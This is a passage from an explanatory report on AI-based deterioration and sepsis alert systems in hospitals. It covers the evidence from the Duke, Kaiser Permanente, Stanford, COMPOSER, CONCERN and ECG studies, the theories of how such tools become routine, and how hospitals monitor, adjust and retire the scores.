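The nurses' role also makes it hard to say how much the model contributed. Royer (2020) reports, in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, that Elish and Watkins wonder whether care improved because regular calls kept sepsis on doctors' minds, rather than because of the app's alerts. If the calls were the reason, a hospital that adopted the model without the nurses might gain little. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model's predictions at another health system in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, but that test cannot show whether the calls would work there.

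Evidence that Sepsis Watch improved care at Duke is thin. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* states that the hospital doubled its compliance with the three-hour steps of the federal sepsis measure, but gives no figures. This must be a different measure from the 51% above, since 51% could not double. The registered study of the programme put all 32,003 patients in a single group, according to Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, so it can only compare them with earlier patients. Any other change in sepsis care over the same period could explain a difference.

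### The Advance Alert Monitor

The strongest evidence for routed alerts comes from Kaiser Permanente, a health system that also insures its patients. Its Advance Alert Monitor scores ward patients every hour on their risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied its introduction at 19 hospitals in Northern California.

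The system sends an alert when a patient's estimated risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours reaches 8%. At that threshold, it catches 49% of the patients who deteriorate and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) describes a programme in which specially trained nurses at a remote site receive the alerts, and ward staff do not see the scores. The remote nurses review each patient's record to judge whether someone needs to go to the bedside. If so, they contact a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who does a standard assessment and calls the patient's physician. The physician can start a rescue protocol (which may include an early move to intensive care), request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. The remote nurses then track the patient's progress and check that staff keep to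 the programme's standards.

Clinicians at two pilot hospitals could see the scores directly on dashboards. According to *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done*, Kaiser Permanente took the scores off those dashboards when it extended the programme. It also staffed the rapid response role around the clock with nurses who had no regular patients.

The 19 hospitals joined one after another between August 2016 and January 2019, so Escobar and colleagues could compare patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one if their hospital had already joined.

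| | Programme running | Programme not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations that reached the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |

The risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (margin of error 10% to 22%), after adjustment for how ill the patients were and for general trends over time. That is about three deaths avoided per 1,000 ward patients, including those who never triggered an alert. Escobar and colleagues also estimate that the programme prevented 520 deaths a year, although three per 1,000 of the 153,000 annual hospitalisations they cite is about 460.

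The raw death rate fell at all 19 hospitals after they joined. A general improvement in care could also produce that pattern, so the adjustment for time is important. The order of joining was random for only the first three hospitals and based on practical considerations for the rest, so the hospitals that joined early may have differed from the others in ways the analysis did not account for.

It is also unclear how the programme would have saved lives. Escobar and colleagues looked for changes in treatment, in how often staff measured vital signs and in patients' resuscitation instructions, and found no clinically significant differences. Patients were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but that does not explain why fewer died. The researchers concede that a broader change in hospital culture might be responsible.

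Other studies of alerts to response teams found different effects on deaths. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas of a British hospital that began sending abnormal vital signs to its rapid response team automatically. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%), but this was a simple before-and-after comparison. In a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, which Escobar and colleagues call more rigorous than their own study, alerts also went to a rapid response team. Patients left hospital sooner, but deaths and intensive care admissions did not change. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser Permanente study, so it could have missed a modest effect on deaths.

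### Alerting the nurse and doctor together

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo et al., 2024) describes four general medicine units at Stanford where high scores on Epic's deterioration model triggered alerts directly to the patient's nurses and physicians, rather than through a separate team. The nurses and physicians had an agreed process for responding together, so the nurse did not first have to persuade a doctor to listen.

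The study compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert and the response to it. Among 963 patients near the threshold, the programme cut the share who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

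This design accounts for differences between patients better than the Kaiser Permanente comparison does, but the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and applies only to patients near the threshold at one hospital. Some of the fall may also reflect a change in who responds, because a nurse and doctor already at the bedside have less need to call the rapid response team, whether or not the patient is any better.

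### Five shared conditions

The Duke and Kaiser Permanente programmes had several things in common besides a model.

| Condition | Duke | Kaiser Permanente |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each alert | The nurse holding the tablet | A remote nurse, then the hospital's rapid response nurse |
| Protected time | Partly: the nurse had other duties around the hospital | Yes: rapid response nurses had no regular patients |
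| An agreed response | A call, then a set list of tests and drugs | A set assessment, then rescue, palliative care or both |
| Permission to escalate | The nurse could phone the senior doctor, but not order treatment | Nurses could bring in the physician, who chose the treatment |
| A record of what was done | Treatment list, note in the patient's record and weekly reports | Remote nurses tracked each patient and checked staff against the standards |

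Stanford clearly shared the agreed response, and its joint alert made escalation easier.

None of these studies tested any of the conditions separately. The Kaiser Permanente and Stanford studies each tested a package of measures, and Duke changed its model, who received the alerts and the follow-up at the same time. The agreed response perhaps has the best support, because it was part of both programmes that had a comparison group and a favourable result. Stanford's result also suggests that a dedicated team is not essential. The evidence for protected time, permission to escalate and record-keeping is what successful programmes did and what their staff said. Programmes that met all five conditions but failed may never have published an account.

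A fair test would keep the model and threshold the same and randomly assign wards to direct or routed alerts. The closest so far is the warfarin trial described earlier, where a hard-to-dismiss pop-up stopped far more orders than a pharmacist's phone call. The pop-up also stopped some orders that patients needed, but the trial shows that a phone call doesn't always get a bigger response than an on-screen alert.

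Many hospitals screen for sepsis but lack some of these conditions. CDC's *Hospital Sepsis Management and Practices* reports on a 2025 survey of 5,430 US hospitals, in which 93% said they had a standard process for detecting sepsis. Only 51% gave the leaders of their sepsis programme enough dedicated time to run it, 36% had a sepsis coordinator, and 31% regularly reported treatment and outcome data to their nursing, physician, unit and hospital leaders. The hospitals were describing their own sepsis programmes in general, with or without AI.

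### The costs of a dedicated team

Staffing is the most obvious cost. Keeping one nurse on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or four to five full-time nurses before holidays and sick leave. Kaiser Permanente spreads its remote team across 21 hospitals, and Escobar and colleagues doubt that many other hospitals could afford this. Duke estimated that building and introducing Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 staff hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person, excluding help from students and trainee doctors.

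Extra attention for flagged patients could also mean less attention for others. At Kaiser Permanente, patients who never triggered an alert were no more likely to die once the programme was running. They stayed in hospital very slightly longer, which may be because staff attention was diverted or may be unrelated to the alerts.

An alert can be lost at each handoff. As an invented example, suppose a nurse passes on 95% of the true alerts, reaches the doctor in time for 85% of those, and persuades the doctor in 70% of the calls. About 57% of the true alerts then lead to treatment. Routing alerts through the nurse is clearly better than sending them directly to doctors if doctors would have acted on 30% of direct alerts, but worse if they would have acted on 65%. Duke's nurses at first phoned a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass messages to the bedside nurse. Duke found early on that this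 handoff was unreliable, and its nurses switched to calling the bedside nurse themselves.

A routed system also depends on a few people. The Duke nurses thought the job needed clinical judgement, a good knowledge of sepsis and the confidence to talk to senior doctors they didn't know. They warned that someone unfamiliar with sepsis might rely too much on the model. These nurses would be hard to replace quickly, because they took months to learn to make these calls well and much of what they learned was never part of the written workflow.

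Finally, the treating team may feel less responsible for a problem that another team is watching. None of these studies measured this, and one Duke physician reported being more alert to sepsis because the Sepsis Watch nurses might call. The risk may be greater where ward staff cannot see the scores. A bedside nurse at Kaiser Permanente might notice that a patient has become confused without knowing that the patient's score is just below the alert threshold. The remote nurse would not get an alert, so neither nurse would know about both the confusion and the score.

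## How a monitoring tool becomes routine

The programmes at Duke and Kaiser Permanente relied on work that continued long after launch. A tool reaches routine use in stages, and different people make the decisions at each one. For example, a hypothetical 300-bed hospital wants a score that estimates each general-ward patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. It buys the score, tests it silently on current patients, pilots it on one ward and then extends it to the others. Someone then has to maintain the score for years and eventually retire it. Researchers have studied the beginning of this process much more than the end.

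### Buying the score

Executives and IT leaders typically choose what to buy, sometimes for a whole group of hospitals. Their choice seems to depend heavily on what they can afford and what their current supplier offers. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals that 69% of non-federal US hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 74% got at least some of it from their electronic health records supplier.

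| Type of hospital | Difference in predictive AI use, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Part of a hospital system, compared with independent | +24 |
| Uses Epic's health records, compared with other suppliers | +21 |
| 400 or more beds, compared with under 100 | +14 |
| Operating margin in the top fifth, compared with the rest | +13 |
| Critical access hospital (small and usually remote), compared with the rest | −8 |
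| In the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with the rest | −6 |

Each difference remains after adjusting for the others, so a small, independent hospital with thin margins has several disadvantages at once. Hospitals in a system can share the cost of a tool and the staff to run it, which may be why system membership makes the largest difference.

The 69% for 2025 and the 71% for 2024 were measured differently, so the drop does not show that use fell. The 2024 figure covers only tools connected to the health record and leaves out hospitals that answered "don't know". The 2025 figure includes unconnected tools and counts "don't know" as not using AI. The answers are also slightly inconsistent, since 70% of hospitals said they used AI to predict inpatients' risks, but only 69% said they used predictive AI at all.

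### Installed or used?

The hospital's chief information officer, who typically answers these surveys, knows whether a score is running but may not know whether nurses look at it. Adoption can far exceed use. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) cites a Norwegian audit of telehealth (care at a distance). By 2013, 75% of hospitals had adopted it in principle, but it accounted for fewer than 1% of outpatient consultations in the specialties that took part.

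Clinicians don't use most of the clinical decision support available to them. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, reviewed studies that reported how much clinicians used such systems and found an average uptake of 34.2%.

A hospital that measures use can still miss wards that haven't adopted a tool if it looks only at the average. Suppose six wards each get 50 alerts from the new score. One ward responds to 90% of its alerts, and the other five respond to 10% each. The hospital's overall response rate is 23%. From that figure alone, it could conclude that all its wards are mildly reluctant to use the score, when one has adopted it and five have not.

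### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the software scores current patients but nobody on the wards sees the results. The data team and a clinical lead can count the alerts each ward would get, choose a threshold and check that the data arrive on time. TREWS had a silent trial at each hospital.

A test on old records can easily miss delays in data entry. Lazzarino (2024), in *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, reports interviews with 22 nurses and senior doctors in three English NHS trusts, which run public hospitals. Some said busy staff entered observations and treatments after the event. One consultant described nursing notes that recorded antibiotics about an hour before the official record showed them being prescribed or given. A score that depends on such entries will be late, and a trial on live data can show by how much.

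This work needs analysts, and many hospitals have few. The surveys don't cover silent trials, but they do cover whether hospitals have tested their models on their own patients. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that 71% of hospitals with predictive models had tested all or most of them for accuracy in 2024, up from 63% a year earlier. The share that had tested all or most of them for bias, meaning whether a model makes more errors for some groups of patients than for others, rose from 45% to 57%.

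The gap between system and independent hospitals is wider for testing predictive AI than for using it. In the 2024 survey, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, and 76% of those users had tested all or most of their models for accuracy. Among independent hospitals, 37% used predictive AI, and 41% of those users had done so. About 65% of all system hospitals had therefore tested all or most of their models, compared with about 15% of independent hospitals.

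The share of hospitals that were unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, according to Huang and colleagues. The rise is so steep that a change in how people answered the survey may explain part of it. Still, a hospital that cannot name the developer will find it hard to get a faulty model fixed.

### Why clinicians take up a new tool

The pilot is the first time clinicians can choose whether to use the score. A manager can switch the tool on, but the ward's nurses and doctors largely determine whether the pilot succeeds.

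The sociologist Everett Rogers developed the best-known theory of how new ideas spread, originally from research on farmers. In his theory, five attributes affect how readily people adopt something new. The table below defines them in much the same way as *The views of health guideline developers on the use of automation* does.

| Attribute | Meaning | The ward score |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | How much better it is than what it replaces | Larger at night, when few senior doctors are present |
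| Compatibility | How well it fits people's values, habits and needs | Good if it appears on a list that nurses already use |
| Complexity | How hard it is to understand and use | Low if every alert calls for the same first step |
| Trialability | Whether people can try it before committing | Good, since one ward can test it for a month |
| Observability | Whether people can see its results | Poor, since nobody sees a cardiac arrest that didn't happen |

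The theory predicts, and the hospital could check, that the score will catch on faster on general wards than in intensive care, where nurses already watch patients closely. It also predicts that nurses will use the score more if the hospital tells them each month what happened to the patients they had alerts about. The interviews in the English trusts fit the first prediction, since staff found sepsis alerts less relevant in intensive care and more useful to less experienced colleagues.

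Greenhalgh, Robert and colleagues (2004), in *Diffusion of Innovations in Service Organizations*, reviewed 13 research traditions and faulted early work on diffusion for looking mainly at individuals and for assuming that new things were better than old ones and that findings from one setting would hold in another. A hospital often adopts a tool before its staff have any opinion of it. The review therefore distinguishes diffusion (passive spread) from dissemination (persuading people to adopt something) and implementation (making it part of an organisation's normal work). It also concludes that the fit between a tool and its setting is usually a better guide than the tool's own attributes. If so, the same software should do well in one hospital and badly in another.

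Comparing two of the English trusts comes close to testing this. Both used the same records system, which staff found awkward, and their sepsis alerts appeared in similar ways. At one trust, staff of all ranks met weekly during the rollout to discuss how the alert should look and work. The trust also kept up its training and cut the number of pop-ups. At the other, staff complained of too many alerts, and the dedicated sepsis team worked only office hours. Lazzarino judged that staff used the alert better at the first trust. However, the trusts also used different rules to detect sepsis, and the study relied on interviews and some observation and did not count how often staff responded. All three trusts were large and well resourced, and no junior doctors took part, though such alerts may help them most.

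### From pilot to routine

A pilot can run on a grant and a few keen people, but a wider rollout needs a permanent budget and the cooperation of wards that never volunteered, so finance directors and department heads now have a say. An earlier analysis that Greenhalgh and colleagues used for their 2017 framework found that the main obstacle changes with the stage: staff acceptance in small pilots, money and organisation in wider local rollouts, and regulation, common standards and security in national rollouts.

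Murray, Treweek and colleagues (2010), in *Normalisation process theory*, describe how a practice becomes so ordinary that people stop noticing it. The theory identifies four kinds of work:

- **Coherence** is making sense of the practice. Nurses need to know what the ward score adds to the vital signs they already check.
- **Cognitive participation** is committing to it. Senior nurses have to think the score is worth their team's time.
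- **Collective action** is doing it. Somebody has to be free to assess flagged patients.
- **Reflexive monitoring** is judging whether it was worth doing. Staff need to hear what happened to the patients.

A British back-pain project shows how a failure in one kind of work can cause failures in the others. It asked family doctors to identify patients at risk of long-term pain with a short decision-support tool and refer them to specially trained physiotherapists. The doctors saw little difference between this and what they already did, and regarded the tool as part of a research study. Many did not turn to the computer until the patient had left. They largely ignored the tool and based referrals on how long the waiting lists were. As a result, few patients reached the new service, and the doctors never saw it help anyone.

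Murray and colleagues add that a normal practice can become abnormal again, and that bad practices, such as overprescribing antibiotics, can become normal too. Dismissing the score's alerts can become routine on a ward as easily as answering them.

Greenhalgh and colleagues built their 2017 framework to explain why health technologies fail to win users, lose them or never spread beyond the first site. It covers seven areas: the illness, the technology, how valuable it is and to whom, the people who must adopt it, the organisation, the wider setting (such as regulation and funding), and how all of these change together over time. Each area can be simple, complicated (many interacting parts) or complex (unpredictable and hard to separate into parts). The researchers followed six British programmes for up to three years. Complicated programmes were difficult but possible to establish, while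 those that were complex in several areas rarely, if ever, became mainstream.

One of the six offered video appointments. By the end of the study, a clinic for young adults with diabetes and a cancer surgery service held about 20% of their follow-up appointments by video. A clinic for pregnant women with diabetes in the same hospital trust had abandoned video. Those women usually saw several clinicians from different departments and kept their own paper notes, so a clinician on a video call did not have the notes.

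By this framework, our hospital's score looks risky. Patients deteriorate for many reasons, the software depends on live data from other systems, and the response may require nurses to challenge doctors. The hospital could simplify the project by starting with patients who have one condition, or by sending the alerts to an existing response team.

### Can these theories predict anything?

The theories sometimes lead to different expectations. Suppose nurses like the score, find it easy to use and have seen it work, but nobody is free to assess the patients it flags. The score does well on all five of Rogers's attributes, so we would expect it to spread. Under normalisation process theory, we would expect it to fade, because nobody can do the work it creates. A hospital using the 2004 review would look at staffing and how well the score fits each ward. A hospital using the 2017 framework would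 also ask whether it can keep paying for the score and whether the supplier will stay in business.

Critics often object that such frameworks explain results better than they predict them. With seven areas and dozens of factors to choose from, an evaluator can always find a reason why a project failed, or a different reason if it succeeded. Greenhalgh and colleagues developed the 2017 framework partly from the six programmes that illustrate it, so its fit with those programmes is weak evidence for it. They say it needs more testing and people should use it to prompt discussion, not as a checklist.

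Removing known barriers doesn't guarantee that people will use a tool. *Acceptance and barriers pertaining to a general practice decision support system* (Arts, Medlock and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for Dutch family doctors that the researchers had designed to avoid problems found in earlier studies. It worked in real time and did not get in the doctors' way, but they seldom used it.

Murray and colleagues defend a more modest use of theory: spotting problems while a project can still change. They also suggest it can act as a "trial killer", leading researchers to drop an idea that has little chance of becoming routine. Dropping the idea could save a lot of money, but then nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. A proper test would have people rate the chances of, say, 40 hospital projects before launch, then compare the ratings with how much staff used each tool two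 years later.

### The first five years

Most evaluations take place soon after a tool's launch. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) sorted 67 papers on hospital systems by how long each system had been running when researchers collected the data. Almost half of the resulting 70 sets of findings came from the first six months, and only 15 from after the second year.

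Whether a tool was useful and fitted clinicians' workflow mattered in every period. Other concerns were more typical of particular periods:

| Time since launch | What the studies tended to report |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | Too little information about how the system works; slower work |
| 7 to 12 months | More skill in using the system; doubts about its input data; delays in care and new kinds of error |
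| 2 to 5 years | Clinicians weigh the advice against their own judgement and reject it when the two conflict |
| Over 5 years | Workarounds for the system's limitations; requests for changes |

Factors specific to individual clinicians, such as their skill and confidence, appeared more often after about six months. A three-month pilot at our hospital could therefore test whether the score fits the ward's routine, but it would probably miss the doubts and errors that come with experience.

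The pattern is only suggestive, because different studies looked at different tools. Most studies from after a tool's fifth year of use concerned drug alerts or other help with prescribing, so the workarounds may have more to do with that kind of software than with its age. A tool that staff hated is also less likely to last five years and appear in a late study. Only 13 of the 67 studies were of purely AI-based systems. Newton and colleagues excluded another 196 papers for not stating how long the system had been in use.

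### Keeping the score accurate and in use

Staff turnover gradually undoes training. If a quarter of our hospital's nurses leave each year and nobody trains their replacements, only about 42% of the nurses will have had the training after three years. Turnover affects support teams too. The two nurses on the English trust's office-hours sepsis team had been in the job for only eight or nine months, and they felt that emergency staff did not always know what the team did. Newton and colleagues found only one study that reported the effect of a changing workforce, and none on how new staff learn to use an existing system.

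The data also change, for example when a hospital replaces a blood test, redesigns a form or starts treating a different mix of patients. In two of the studies that Newton and colleagues reviewed, changes to related software disrupted how clinicians used the tool, in one case more than five years after launch. Accuracy can vary even within a few months. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 over 19 weeks of use, though some of that variation may be chance.

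Many hospitals would not notice such a change quickly. In 2024, 58% of hospitals with predictive models monitored them after launch, according to Huang and colleagues. The survey's fuller breakdown shows that these hospitals monitored all or most of their models, and about another fifth monitored some.

Monitoring is harder than it sounds because a score that works can look as though it is failing. Suppose that at launch 40 of every 1,000 patients on our hospital's wards deteriorate, and the score flags 60% of them and 5% of the rest. A year later, the PPV has fallen. Two very different events could explain this:

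| Situation | Patients flagged | Flagged patients who deteriorate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 72 | 24 | 33% |
| The wards now take healthier patients, and only 20 in 1,000 deteriorate | 61 | 12 | 20% |
| Staff respond to the alerts and prevent half of the deteriorations | 72 | 12 | 17% |

The bottom row is a success, but it has the lowest PPV. A hospital that looked only at PPV might raise the threshold or retrain the model so that it no longer flagged the patients it was helping. The silent trial is valuable partly because it is the last chance to measure the score's accuracy before the alerts change what happens to patients. After that, the hospital also needs to check what staff did about each alert and whether the mix of patients has changed.

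### Who may change the threshold or switch the score off

In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating it. The most common were a dedicated committee (66%) and department heads (60%). The survey did not cover who could change a threshold or switch a model off, and those accountable for evaluation may not have that power.

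Our hospital would benefit from settling this before launch. A broken data feed can produce dozens of false alerts in an hour, or no alerts when there should be several, so someone with authority to pause the score needs to be on duty at all times. Changing the threshold is less urgent and involves a trade-off between missed patients and extra work. A committee that includes ward nurses and the response team could make that decision and should record the reason. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before updating the model, since an update can change the number of alerts even if the threshold stays the same.

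Pausing the score carries risk once staff depend on it. One nurse in the English study worried that colleagues could fixate on the number and neglect core nursing skills. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that people lose the ability to check AI unless their employers give them enough practice. Their argument comes from a workshop and they have no data on it, but it is a good reason for ward staff to keep practising the checks they would use without the score.

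Retiring a tool probably gets less attention than any other stage. Newton and colleagues found no factors related to the implementation process, such as user feedback or system monitoring, in studies from after the second year. The 2004 review left sustainability out of its published article because so little research existed. Sometimes a tool is retired because its supplier leaves the market, which Greenhalgh and colleagues consider a particular risk with small and medium-sized companies. Otherwise a hospital has to choose to remove it, and the incentives favour leaving it on, because the person who switched it off might be blamed if a patient later came to harm, while nobody is blamed for one more ignored alert.

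A fixed review date would make the score easier to retire, because someone would then have to justify keeping it. If the hospital plans to replace the score, it can run the new one silently alongside the old one for a few months. The data team can then see which patients only the old score flags before the hospital turns it off.

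## Whether acting on alerts improves outcomes

Staff can use a score every day and respond to nearly all its alerts without improving patients' outcomes. Responding may not help because no good treatment exists, treatment has already started, or it is too late. It can also do harm, as when the hard-to-dismiss warfarin alert delayed treatment that patients needed.

The share of alerts that staff act on doesn't measure whether patients benefit. Suppose a hospital's staff act on 90% of 1,000 sepsis alerts, and 15% of the alerts they act on are real. They respond to 135 real cases, but doctors were already treating 95 of them. For the other 40, earlier treatment cuts the risk of death from 15% to 12%, which saves about one life. Staff also act on 765 false alerts. If unneeded treatment seriously harms 1 in 100 of those patients, about eight are harmed for the one life saved.

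Comparing the alerts that staff acted on with the rest is also misleading, both in the TREWS survival figures and in a study of COMPOSER, the sepsis model in San Diego. Boussina and colleagues estimate that an 80-year-old man would get antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse answered the alert with "will notify MD immediately", and after 14.5 hours if the nurse chose "no infection suspected". They suggest that notifying the doctor led to faster treatment, but nurses presumably notified doctors about the patients with the clearest infections.

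### Study designs and how they mislead

A fair test compares everyone who could have had an alert with similar patients who could not, whether or not staff responded.

| Design | Who is compared | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Patients before and after launch | Anything else that changed in the meantime |
| Before-and-after with comparison wards | The change on alert wards and the change on other wards | The wards might have diverged anyway |
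| Staggered rollout | Wards that have started and wards still waiting | General trends; waiting wards may prepare early |
| Randomised by patient | Patients of the same clinicians | Clinicians may treat control patients differently because of the alerts |
| Randomised by clinician | Patients of different clinicians | Clinicians share patients and talk to each other |
| Randomised by ward | Patients on different wards | A small number of wards may differ by chance; staff and patients move |

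Most studies of electronic warning scores have compared outcomes before and after the scores were introduced. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) point out in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that other events at the time can badly distort such comparisons. Comparison wards without alerts help because an event that affected the whole hospital should show up in both groups. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, a deterioration alert, compared 13,649 general medicine admissions with 8,470 admissions to specialist wards that had no alerts.

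Study design seems to affect the results. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* covers ten non-randomised studies of alerts for kidney injury, seven of which found that patients did better. Three randomised trials found less benefit and some signs of harm.

Randomising by patient creates two similar groups, but the same clinicians usually treat both. Suppose an alert raises the share of patients who get the right treatment from 40% to 60%. If doctors learn from the alerts and start treating 50% of control patients correctly, the trial will measure a gain of 10 points instead of 20. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients. Researchers call this learning contamination, and it makes alerts look less useful than they are. A trial can also overstate the benefit of alerts if doctors spend more time on flagged patients and less on the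 others, because the control group then does worse.

Randomising by clinician is difficult in hospitals because so many people treat each patient. Randomising by ward avoids much of the contamination, but patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

total patients ÷ [1 + (patients per ward − 1) × correlation within wards]

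With 60,000 patients on 74 wards and a correlation of just 0.005, the trial is as informative as one with about 12,000 unrelated patients.

### Four contrasting results

COMPOSER was evaluated in a before-and-after study. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial that randomised hospital units to test CONCERN, an early-warning system based on nurses' records. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested alerts from an AI model that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested pop-up alerts about sudden loss of kidney function.

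| Alert | Design and size | Response | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | Before-and-after; 6,217 sepsis patients in two emergency departments | Nurses chose to notify a doctor after about 55% of alerts | 9.5% in hospital | 11.4% in hospital (estimate) |
| CONCERN | Randomised by unit; about 60,000 admissions, 74 units | More unplanned moves to intensive care | 0.55% in hospital | 0.95% in hospital |
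| ECG | Randomised by patient; 15,965 patients, 39 physicians | More intensive care for high-risk patients | 3.6% within 90 days | 4.3% within 90 days |
| Kidney injury | Randomised by patient; 6,030 patients, six hospitals | Slightly more fluids and tests | 8.9% within 14 days | 8.9% within 14 days |

The death rates are not comparable between rows because the patients and follow-up periods differ.

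### COMPOSER

The reported benefit at UC San Diego depends heavily on the estimate that 11.4% of patients would have died without the alerts. Boussina and colleagues got this figure from a statistical model that used data from the 705 days before launch to predict deaths in the 145 days after it, allowing for season, patient numbers and how ill patients were. The actual death rate was 10.3% before launch and fell by 0.8 percentage points afterwards. The other 1.1 points of the reported benefit come from the model's prediction that the rate would have risen. That prediction is plausible, since the alerts ran from December to April and sepsis is deadlier in winter. The uncertainty range for the whole benefit is 0.3 to 3.5 points.

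Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that serves many disadvantaged patients. Care also changed only modestly, with 53% of patients receiving all the recommended sepsis care, against an expected 48%, and 84.6% getting antibiotics on time, against 82.8%.

As with TREWS, the definition of sepsis depended partly on what doctors ordered. If the alerts led them to test and treat milder infections, the death rate would fall even if the alerts saved no one. The number of cases rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day. Winter could explain that rise, and patients were about as ill at the onset of sepsis as before, so milder cases are unlikely to account for the whole fall in the death rate.

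*Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm* (Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues, 2024) reports survey responses from 114 staff about an alert for one of their patients. The alert was useful according to 38%, while 39% were neutral and 23% did not find it useful. Among doctors with up to five years' experience, 14% said the alert had changed what they did, but none of the more experienced doctors said so.

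The 14% seems too small to explain the whole fall in deaths, though Ramesh and colleagues think it may be a major reason for it. If doctors changed their treatment of 14% of the 1,152 sepsis patients after launch, that would be about 161 people, of whom we would expect 18 to die. Saving all 18 would still be fewer than the 22 additional survivors that Boussina and colleagues estimate. However, the patients whose treatment changed may have been sicker than average, nurses may have acted on their own or become more watchful in general, and the survey took place after the study period. Still, the comparison gives some reason to think that the alerts saved fewer than 22 lives.

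The alerts at least placed little burden on nurses, who each got fewer than two a month. Nurses closed only about 6% without answering, and that share stayed steady over the five months. By contrast, *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) reports that 62 of 80 trainee doctors at Penn State found their hospital's sepsis pop-up unhelpful. That pop-up followed fixed rules and appeared whenever a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met them. Only 14% of trainees answered the survey, so those with complaints may be overrepresented.

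Boussina and colleagues did not study patients who turned out not to have sepsis. In earlier tests, about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were for patients who had sepsis. If that held in use, about 190 of the 235 alerts each month were false, and nobody measured how many of these false alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics.

### CONCERN

A worried nurse checks on a patient more often and at unusual times. The CONCERN system looks for such patterns in nurses' records and turns them into an hourly risk score, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The records already contain this information, but doctors may not notice that a nurse has started checking a patient every hour.

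The difference is one fewer death for every 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports a 35.6% reduction in risk. This is a very large effect for a risk score, more than twice the 16% in the Kaiser Permanente study. Randomisation makes it more credible than COMPOSER's result, but 74 units is a fairly small number to randomise. The trial also counted only deaths in hospital, so it would have missed patients who died soon after going home.

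Clinicians on the CONCERN units made more unplanned transfers to intensive care. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed such transfers among the bad outcomes the system should reduce. A transfer can mean that staff caught a patient's decline early or that they missed it until it was severe. In the Stanford study, there were fewer emergency calls and transfers near the alert threshold, but Hakimzada notes that deaths did not fall. A hospital that judged alerts only by transfers would have preferred Stanford's result to CONCERN's.

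News reports in 2025 said that patients' stays were 11.2% shorter with CONCERN. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a later correction that puts the reduction at 4%, with a margin of error from 1% to 7%.

### The electrocardiogram trial

The ECG model estimated each patient's risk of dying and warned the physician if the estimate was above the 95th percentile for the general patient population. About 10% of the emergency and hospital patients in the trial scored that high. Deaths decreased mainly in this group, where the risk of dying was 31% lower with alerts (margin of error 10% to 47%). We would expect this pattern if the alerts worked, since the other patients' physicians got no warning.

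Lin and colleagues say they do not fully understand how the alerts worked. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart problems in the alert group, compared with 2.4% in the control group. If each group had about 800 high-risk patients, those rates mean roughly 2 and 19 deaths. That difference would explain only about a third of the overall difference of about 56 deaths. Most of the rest presumably came from conditions such as cancer and sepsis, which high scores also predicted. An ECG warning might lead a physician to examine such a patient more thoroughly.

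The margin of error for the whole trial runs from a 1% to a 30% reduction in risk, so it only just excludes no effect. The same 39 physicians treated patients in both groups. They may have applied what they learned to control patients, which would hide some of the benefit, or given flagged patients intensive care beds that control patients needed, which would exaggerate it. Many of the authors may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the model.

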